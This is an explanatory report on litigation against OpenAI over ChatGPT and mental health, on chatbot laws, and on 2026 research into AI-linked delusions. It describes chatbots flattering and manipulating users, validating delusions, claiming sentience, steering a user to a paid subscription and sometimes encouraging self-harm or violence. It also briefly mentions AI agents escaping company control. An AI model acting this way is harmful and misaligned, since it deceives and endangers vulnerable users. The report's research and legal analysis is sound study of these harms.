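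The ruling lets the estate continue, so OpenAI must defend itself in two courts over the same conversations, and the courts could reach different conclusions. The ruling does not show that the estate's claims are strong.

On the same day, Judge Harold Kahn of San Francisco Superior Court ordered OpenAI to keep one man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May. His former girlfriend alleges that he used ChatGPT to harass her while it fuelled his delusions about her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The temporary emergency order did not require Kahn to decide whether OpenAI was liable.

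### Why the states sued over safety claims

On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten claims, nine of which are also against Altman personally. Four of the ten are under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

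Eight more states sued separately on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers, and their complaints have long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main accusation as unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users and made them dependent. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman under consumer-protection law on 23 October, calling ChatGPT harmful and addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

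A state can avoid much of the difficulty in the private cases by suing over deception. Under Florida's law, a deceptive act is a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. Florida quotes OpenAI's line that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". To show that this was misleading, the state can present several teenagers' conversations and published tests together, without proving that ChatGPT caused any one death. Whether ChatGPT is a product also matters less, because the law covers services too. The free-speech defence is weaker, since the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising.

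The states have to show that OpenAI made claims specific enough to be false. "Safe by default" is fairly specific, but it would be hard to disprove OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission". Suing for false advertising also doesn't always avoid Section 230. In September a federal judge in California dismissed, for now, a suit accusing Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe despite scam apps, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. That ruling may not help OpenAI much, because scammers supplied those apps, whereas OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's replies.

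Florida's evidence is uneven. The strongest evidence on mental health concerns Brooks. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety leader, found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. ChatGPT also told Brooks that he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory, and he immediately bought one. Florida presents this as part of a design to profit from delusions. The exchange is ugly, but one reply is weak evidence of what OpenAI intended.

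Florida also cites the MIT Media Lab trial to support its claims about addiction, without mentioning that the link between heavier use and loneliness was not a randomised result. It accuses OpenAI of taking no steps to keep minors from using ChatGPT, although it mentions the September 2025 parental controls in its own complaint. OpenAI had also been estimating users' ages since January, which is not the same as verifying them but makes Florida's description look incomplete.

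Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them, and to make the company get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13. It also wants damages, including punitive damages, and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the state's consumer law. The total penalty would depend heavily on how the court counts violations. If misleading 50,000 Floridians counted as 50,000 violations, the maximum would be $500 million, but if each of 50 advertisements counted as one violation, it would be $500,000.

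On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). The court had apparently issued no public ruling on the request by early December.

OpenAI's formal answers to the state suits do not seem to have become public by then either. In a February statement about the private cases, the company promised to handle them with care and respect and asked people to reserve judgement, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. Against the states, it will presumably point to its age prediction, parental alerts and ChatGPT for Teens. These would help show that its current safety claims are true, but would do less to support claims it made before those safeguards existed.

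### Altman's hiring post as evidence

Florida did not cite Altman's post, though it looks like useful evidence that OpenAI knew of a danger. Nine of the 12 original cases in JCCP 5431 began before he published it, so their first complaints could not have cited it. Bernard and Hendrix report that the October state suits cite OpenAI's own admissions, but the admissions they describe concern AI agents that escaped the company's control.

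To show that Altman knew of ChatGPT's dangers, Florida quoted his 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". It also used the risk of human extinction to argue that ChatGPT was defectively designed. Fear of a future superintelligence is very weak evidence about whether GPT-4o was safe for a depressed teenager. Altman's hiring post is much more relevant, because in it he named mental health as a problem with existing models.

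Altman wrote the post after the injuries in those nine cases, so it can't directly show what OpenAI knew beforehand, and its phrase "potential impact" is cautious. The post would be more useful as evidence to someone harmed in 2026. Even then, OpenAI's October 2025 report would be better evidence, because it gave numbers of users in distress and described the replies OpenAI considered unsafe.

### Laws on chatbots and self-harm

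California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, and it excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT seems to fit the definition because people use it for much more than such purposes, though OpenAI could dispute this.

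As enacted in October 2025, the law requires the operator of such a chatbot to:

- tell users that it is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services
- remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or encouraging sexual conduct

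From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

A second California law, AB 316, took effect on the same date. It bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can still dispute causation or argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

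New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also tell all users, including adults, that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours as it continues. The state's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

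A referral requirement would probably have changed little for Adam Raine, since OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The requirement in California's SB 243 to prevent harmful content addresses his family's allegations more directly, but the law lets operators write their own protocols. Neither SB 243 nor New York's law addresses delusions. Brooks already knew ChatGPT was not human, and regular reminders of this would not have answered his repeated question about whether his theory was real.

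## Whether chatbots cause these harms: the research of 2026

By December 2026, researchers had not settled the question of causation that the courts also face. If someone has delusions while using ChatGPT heavily, there are at least four possible explanations:

- The chatbot caused an illness that the person would not otherwise have had.
- The person was already ill, and the chatbot made the illness worse.
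- The person was becoming ill anyway and turned to the chatbot for that reason.
- The chatbot is only what the delusion is about. Psychiatric work from 1919 described patients' belief in an "influencing machine" with invisible wires, and no such machine had made them ill.

Several of these can apply to the same person. Someone at the start of a manic episode might talk to ChatGPT all night because they can't sleep, and its replies might then make them worse. A safer chatbot would still help that person, but would do little for someone whose delusion merely mentions AI.

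### Patients' records

The study that best separates the four explanations comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where clinicians had noticed more patients with delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, searched the centre's records for words such as "ChatGPT". They kept patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis, and three raters read the notes. This left 73 patients:

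- 28 had psychosis that the raters linked to chatbot use
- 17 had used chatbots in ways the raters judged neutral
- 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes held no evidence that they had used it

Delusions that were merely about AI were as common as psychosis linked to using it. Some patients in the last group may have used a chatbot without anyone recording it.

The raters also judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of the 28 linked cases and was the object of the delusion in 21%, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). They found that it had rarely set off new symptoms. Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean blog post about the study, counts three such patients. The raters based all of these judgements on clinical notes from one hospital, using a rating system that nobody has clinically validated.

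About 61% of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no known use of it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in early psychosis are vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about confusing experiences. If Sheffield is right, the illness often starts first and leads the person to use a chatbot, which then makes the illness worse.

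Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The months after the release made up about 57% of the time the study covered, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. The excess fits the theory that GPT-4o's sycophancy did harm, but many more people were also using chatbots by then.

The 28 cases came from 215,712 patients who received mental-health care between December 2022 and April 2026, a rate of 0.013%. The true rate is probably higher, because a search of the records can only find chatbot use that a clinician noted. The rate also covers all mental-health patients, many of whom had no psychosis to worsen.

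*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2025) describes a similar search in Denmark that included misspellings such as "ChatGBT". The search found 181 notes on 126 patients, PsyPost reported. The researchers judged that 38 of these patients had possibly been harmed, 11 of them through worsened delusions. They had screened nearly 54,000 patients, according to Fortune (2026), so the rate of possible harm was about 0.07%. That is roughly five times Vanderbilt's rate, but the Danish researchers counted any kind of possible harm.

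Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who had proposed in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions, told Aarhus University that "we now know enough to say" they are risky for people with severe mental illness. This is sensible advice, since such patients lose little by being cautious. The study is a limited test of the hypothesis, because a search for harmful cases can support it but can hardly refute it. The number of notes mentioning possible harm also rose over time, which could mean more harm, more chatbot use or more doctors asking about it.

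The evidence that a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone with no history of it comes mostly from single cases. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who became delusional while using a chatbot. According to López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, she had worked on language models and hoped the chatbot could digitally bring back her brother, who had died three years earlier. She had also been losing sleep, which can help bring on psychosis or be an early sign of it, so the cause is uncertain even in this case.

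In other published cases, the illness clearly didn't begin with the chatbot. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man already diagnosed with first-episode psychosis who was responding poorly to medication when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

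### The chat-log study

Medical notes rarely record what the chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, March 2026) analysed chat logs from 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had reported it. Researchers later used these logs to build DelusionEval. The participants came through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. One participant had died by suicide.

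The researchers wrote descriptions of 28 behaviours, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check every message for each behaviour, then compared 560 of its judgements with those of human raters. Gemini usually agreed with the human majority, but on some behaviours, such as a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities, agreement was barely better than chance.

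Users expressed delusions in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of theirs and attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. Moore and colleagues say in one place that more than 70% of chatbot messages showed some form of sycophancy, and in another that more than 80% did.

In response to 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. In response to 82 messages about violence towards others, it encouraged violence in either 17% or 33% of cases (the paper gives both figures).

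Conversations lasted more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. The chatbot's romantic replies may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may both talk longer and prompt more romantic replies. The researchers acknowledged that their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

A larger gap is that the study included no unharmed users. Moore and colleagues removed logs that showed no delusions, which was reasonable for describing delusional spirals but left nothing to compare the spirals with. If GPT-4o, which accounted for most of the chats, flattered contented heavy users just as often, flattery alone would not explain why these 19 people became deluded. OpenAI and Google gave the researchers free use of their models, and OpenAI also made a gift.

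*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of logs to study how chatbots and users influenced each other. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs, but chatbots tend to write longer messages, which leave more room for a delusional statement.

The team then fitted two statistical models of how delusional statements follow one another. The first allowed only users to influence the chatbot, while the second allowed influence in both directions. The second model fitted much better (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom, where anything above about 8 is significant). So what the chatbot wrote helps predict what the user wrote later, even after allowing for the user's influence on the chatbot.

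This is the best evidence from real conversations that chatbots make delusions worse, but it is a finding about prediction and doesn't establish cause. If a user's mania intensified over an evening, the user and the chatbot might both become more extreme, with the change appearing first in the chatbot's longer replies.

### The 185 reports

The Human Line Project also collected written accounts of harm through its website from August 2025 to February 2026. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analyzed 185 of these accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (September 2026), after discarding duplicates and reports with too little detail. The affected people wrote 95 of the 185, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90.

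Pairs of raters with clinical experience found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports (55.1%). The chatbot had validated the belief in half of these. Grandiose delusions were 1.7 times as common as persecutory ones, as one might expect if flattery were shaping the delusions. More than half of all the reports mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned a relationship breakdown, and a sixth mentioned a lost job. Four reports described a death by suicide.

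Morrin and colleagues report an earlier psychiatric diagnosis in 32.4% of cases, but this average is misleading because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses. The rate was 54.7% among people writing about themselves and 8.9% in reports by others, and the higher figure is probably closer to the truth.

The raters judged that 44.9% of the reports suggested a new mental illness and 11.4% a worsening of an old one. This is almost the reverse of the Vanderbilt pattern. The raters often disagreed about which illnesses were new (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.35), and a relative may not know about earlier symptoms. A hospital also sees different people from a support group, whose members have already concluded that a chatbot harmed them.

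In most reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that this period followed the sycophantic GPT-4o update and the extension of ChatGPT's memory. It also coincides with the first wave of press coverage and the opening of the survey, both of which would bring in reports of recent cases.

The researchers call their results a preliminary signal, not evidence of causation or of how common the problem is. Two of them have OpenAI funding for other mental-health research.

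### How a rational user could be misled

In February, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a mathematical model to study how a chatbot's replies could strengthen false beliefs, and whether the user has to be ill or careless for this to happen. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, someone who adjusts their confidence to new evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes.

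The user is trying to decide whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are dangerous. In the simulation the claim is false, and the user starts out 50% confident in it. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states a view. If they are 60% confident that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that they say so.
2. The chatbot privately gathers two facts, such as a study finding no link to autism and a report of a severe allergic reaction.
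3. The chatbot chooses a reply. With probability π, it gives whichever reply most strengthens the view the user just stated, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates their confidence, assuming that the chatbot chose at random.

The update follows Bayes' rule:

New odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if the claim is true ÷ chance of this reply if it is false)

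Chandra and colleagues assumed that each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. A supporting reply therefore multiplies the user's odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and an opposing reply divides them by 1.5. Suppose the user voices the false claim each time and the chatbot always backs it up:

| Supporting replies | Odds that the claim is true | User's confidence |
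| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99% |

As users grow more confident in a claim, they become more likely to repeat it, and the chatbot then supports it again. The chatbot agrees with whatever the user said last rather than promoting a particular view, so some users become more confident in true beliefs and others in false ones.

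The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy (π) and counted how many users reached 99% confidence in the false claim. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached half at π = 1. A chatbot that invented replies at random, regardless of the user's view, misled fewer users than a sycophantic one, so sycophancy did harm beyond that of the false replies alone.

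Limiting the chatbot to true statements helped but did not solve the problem, because it could still select which facts to report. Each of the two facts available to it has a 40% chance of supporting the false claim that vaccines are dangerous. When the user makes that claim, a chatbot that always flatters can report a true fact that supports them 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When the user says that vaccines are safe, it reports a fact against vaccines only if both facts are against them, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²).

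Once the user is more than about 71% confident in the false claim, these replies support it more often than they oppose it. True facts then make the user more confident in the claim, because the user mistakes selected facts for a random sample. With these numbers, I calculate that about 15% of users would eventually reach 99% confidence in it, compared with under 1% for an impartial chatbot.

Chandra and colleagues then warned the user that the chatbot might flatter, and the user estimated from its replies how much it did so. The warning greatly reduced the rate of spirals, but at moderate levels of sycophancy the rate stayed above that with an impartial chatbot. Very heavy flattery caused fewer spirals than moderate flattery because the user noticed it. A chatbot that flattered by selecting true facts misled warned users more often than one that made facts up, probably because selection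 is harder to detect than invention.

### What the model leaves out

The model shows that a user can spiral without being irrational or ill, which is a useful reply to anyone who blames the users. It doesn't show how often real people spiral, or that Eugene Torres or Allan Brooks did so for the reason the model describes.

I think "ideal Bayesians" in the title slightly overstates the main result. The unwarned user reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot, so it isn't surprising that they go wrong. The warned user is a better test of ideal reasoning, and the effect is much smaller in that case.

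The user's initial confidence also matters. Few people are 50% confident that they have found a secret flaw in the world's encryption. A user who starts at 1% needs 23 supporting replies in a row to reach 99%, and would rarely mention the idea. Chandra and colleagues found that a more sceptical start makes spirals less common but doesn't change the pattern.

They also treat their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist. But this user's only source of information is the chatbot. Real people can ask a friend, or another chatbot, as Brooks eventually did. The simulated user would also drop the false belief given enough contrary evidence, so it doesn't have a delusion in the psychiatric sense. The model describes how people become confident in something false, which may be only the first stage of an illness.

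### The missing experiment

Together, these studies make it likely that chatbots worsen delusions in some people who are already ill or becoming ill. In some other patients, AI is fairly clearly just the subject of the delusions. It is still unknown whether a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. A few cases look like this, but none of these studies followed people from before they began using a chatbot.

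Psychiatrists gave ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and 79 ordinary ones, according to The Washington Times (2026). Every version they tested often responded inappropriately to the first set, and the free version did worst. The study, which Psychiatric News (2026) also covered, doesn't show whether ChatGPT causes harm, because it measured the chatbot's replies and not their effect on anyone.

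OpenAI is in a much better position to find out, because it runs A/B tests of new versions. If it assigns the versions at random, it could check which group later shows more signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose 0.07% of users show such signs in a week and a more flattering model raises this to 0.084%. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 600,000 users in each group, which is a lot for a medical trial but not for ChatGPT.

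It would be wrong for OpenAI to give people a model it expected to harm them, but it could analyse tests it has already run, including its test of the April 2025 update. It does not seem to have published such an analysis. It would also help if companies shared anonymised data on harm and borderline cases with independent researchers, as Moore and colleagues have asked.

### Whether it is a distinct condition

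Psychiatrists also disagree about whether AI-associated psychosis deserves its own diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues set out both sides without choosing one.

The main practical argument for a diagnosis is that doctors are more likely to notice something that has a name. After gaming disorder entered the diagnostic manuals, awareness of problem gaming grew. Agreed criteria would also let researchers count cases consistently, and let regulators record them as they record the side effects of medicines.

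Supporters can add that the illness looks different. People have long had delusions about technology such as radio, but a chatbot can reply to the user and help develop the delusion. The closest existing concept is folie à deux, in which two people share a delusion, with the chatbot in place of the second person.

The main argument against a new diagnosis is that existing ones may be enough. Doctors can record a brief psychotic disorder, or a relapse of an earlier one, and list chatbot use as a contributing factor, as they would a bereavement. The popular name "AI psychosis" also implies a cause and may add to the stigma of mental illness. It is too narrow because it could draw attention away from mania, eating disorders, or people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who repeatedly seek reassurance from a chatbot. Once a label is well known, people may begin to interpret their own experiences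 through it.

The American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) refers to "AI-induced psychological harm", which assumes causation. A literature review, *The Parallel Consultation*, instead concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That seems right about causing psychosis but a little too strict about worsening it, given the Vanderbilt and chat-log studies.

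A separate diagnosis would be easier to justify if these patients recovered differently or needed different treatment, for example if their delusions usually faded soon after they stopped using the chatbot. Nobody has shown this yet, and the Vanderbilt cases look more like ordinary psychosis with an additional aggravating factor.

Au Yeung and colleagues recommend that doctors take a "technological history" by asking patients which chatbots they use, for how long, whether they use them at night, and what happens when they stop. Doctors can do this without a new diagnosis, and learning what happens when patients stop would help to decide whether one is needed.

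### Evidence that chatbots help

Many people may also have benefited from using chatbots for mental health. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 24% of American adults said they had used them this way.

The strongest evidence of benefit is a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, which Moore and colleagues also cite. Adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used it had significantly fewer symptoms than those on a waiting list. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than any of the studies of harm. But people on a waiting list receive nothing and know it, so the trial can't show whether Therabot was better than a self-help book or a daily sympathetic message.

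*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, tested a wellbeing app called Flourish over a semester. When researchers asked participants about their experience with the app, 58% described better overall well-being. People who have just used an app for months may be inclined to speak well of it, and the researchers want future trials to compare Flourish with another active treatment.

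Two other studies had no comparison group. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to a year. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, for four weeks and also monitored them for inflated self-perception, a harm earlier studies had rarely checked for.

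Improvement in studies like these is hard to interpret because people tend to seek help when they feel worst. Suppose someone's distress score varies between 8 and 16 and averages 12. If they download an app on a day when they score 15, they'll probably score lower a month later even if the app has no effect.

All four chatbots were built for mental health, so the results are weak evidence about ChatGPT. The OpenAI and MIT trial used ChatGPT but had no comparison group without a chatbot.

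Moore and colleagues also cite research in which people rated chatbots' replies as more empathetic than therapists'. Those ratings are encouraging for someone who wants comfort, but the April 2025 update showed that people's approval is a poor measure of what helps them.

A chatbot could relieve mild distress in most users while making a few seriously ill, and small studies would mostly detect the relief.
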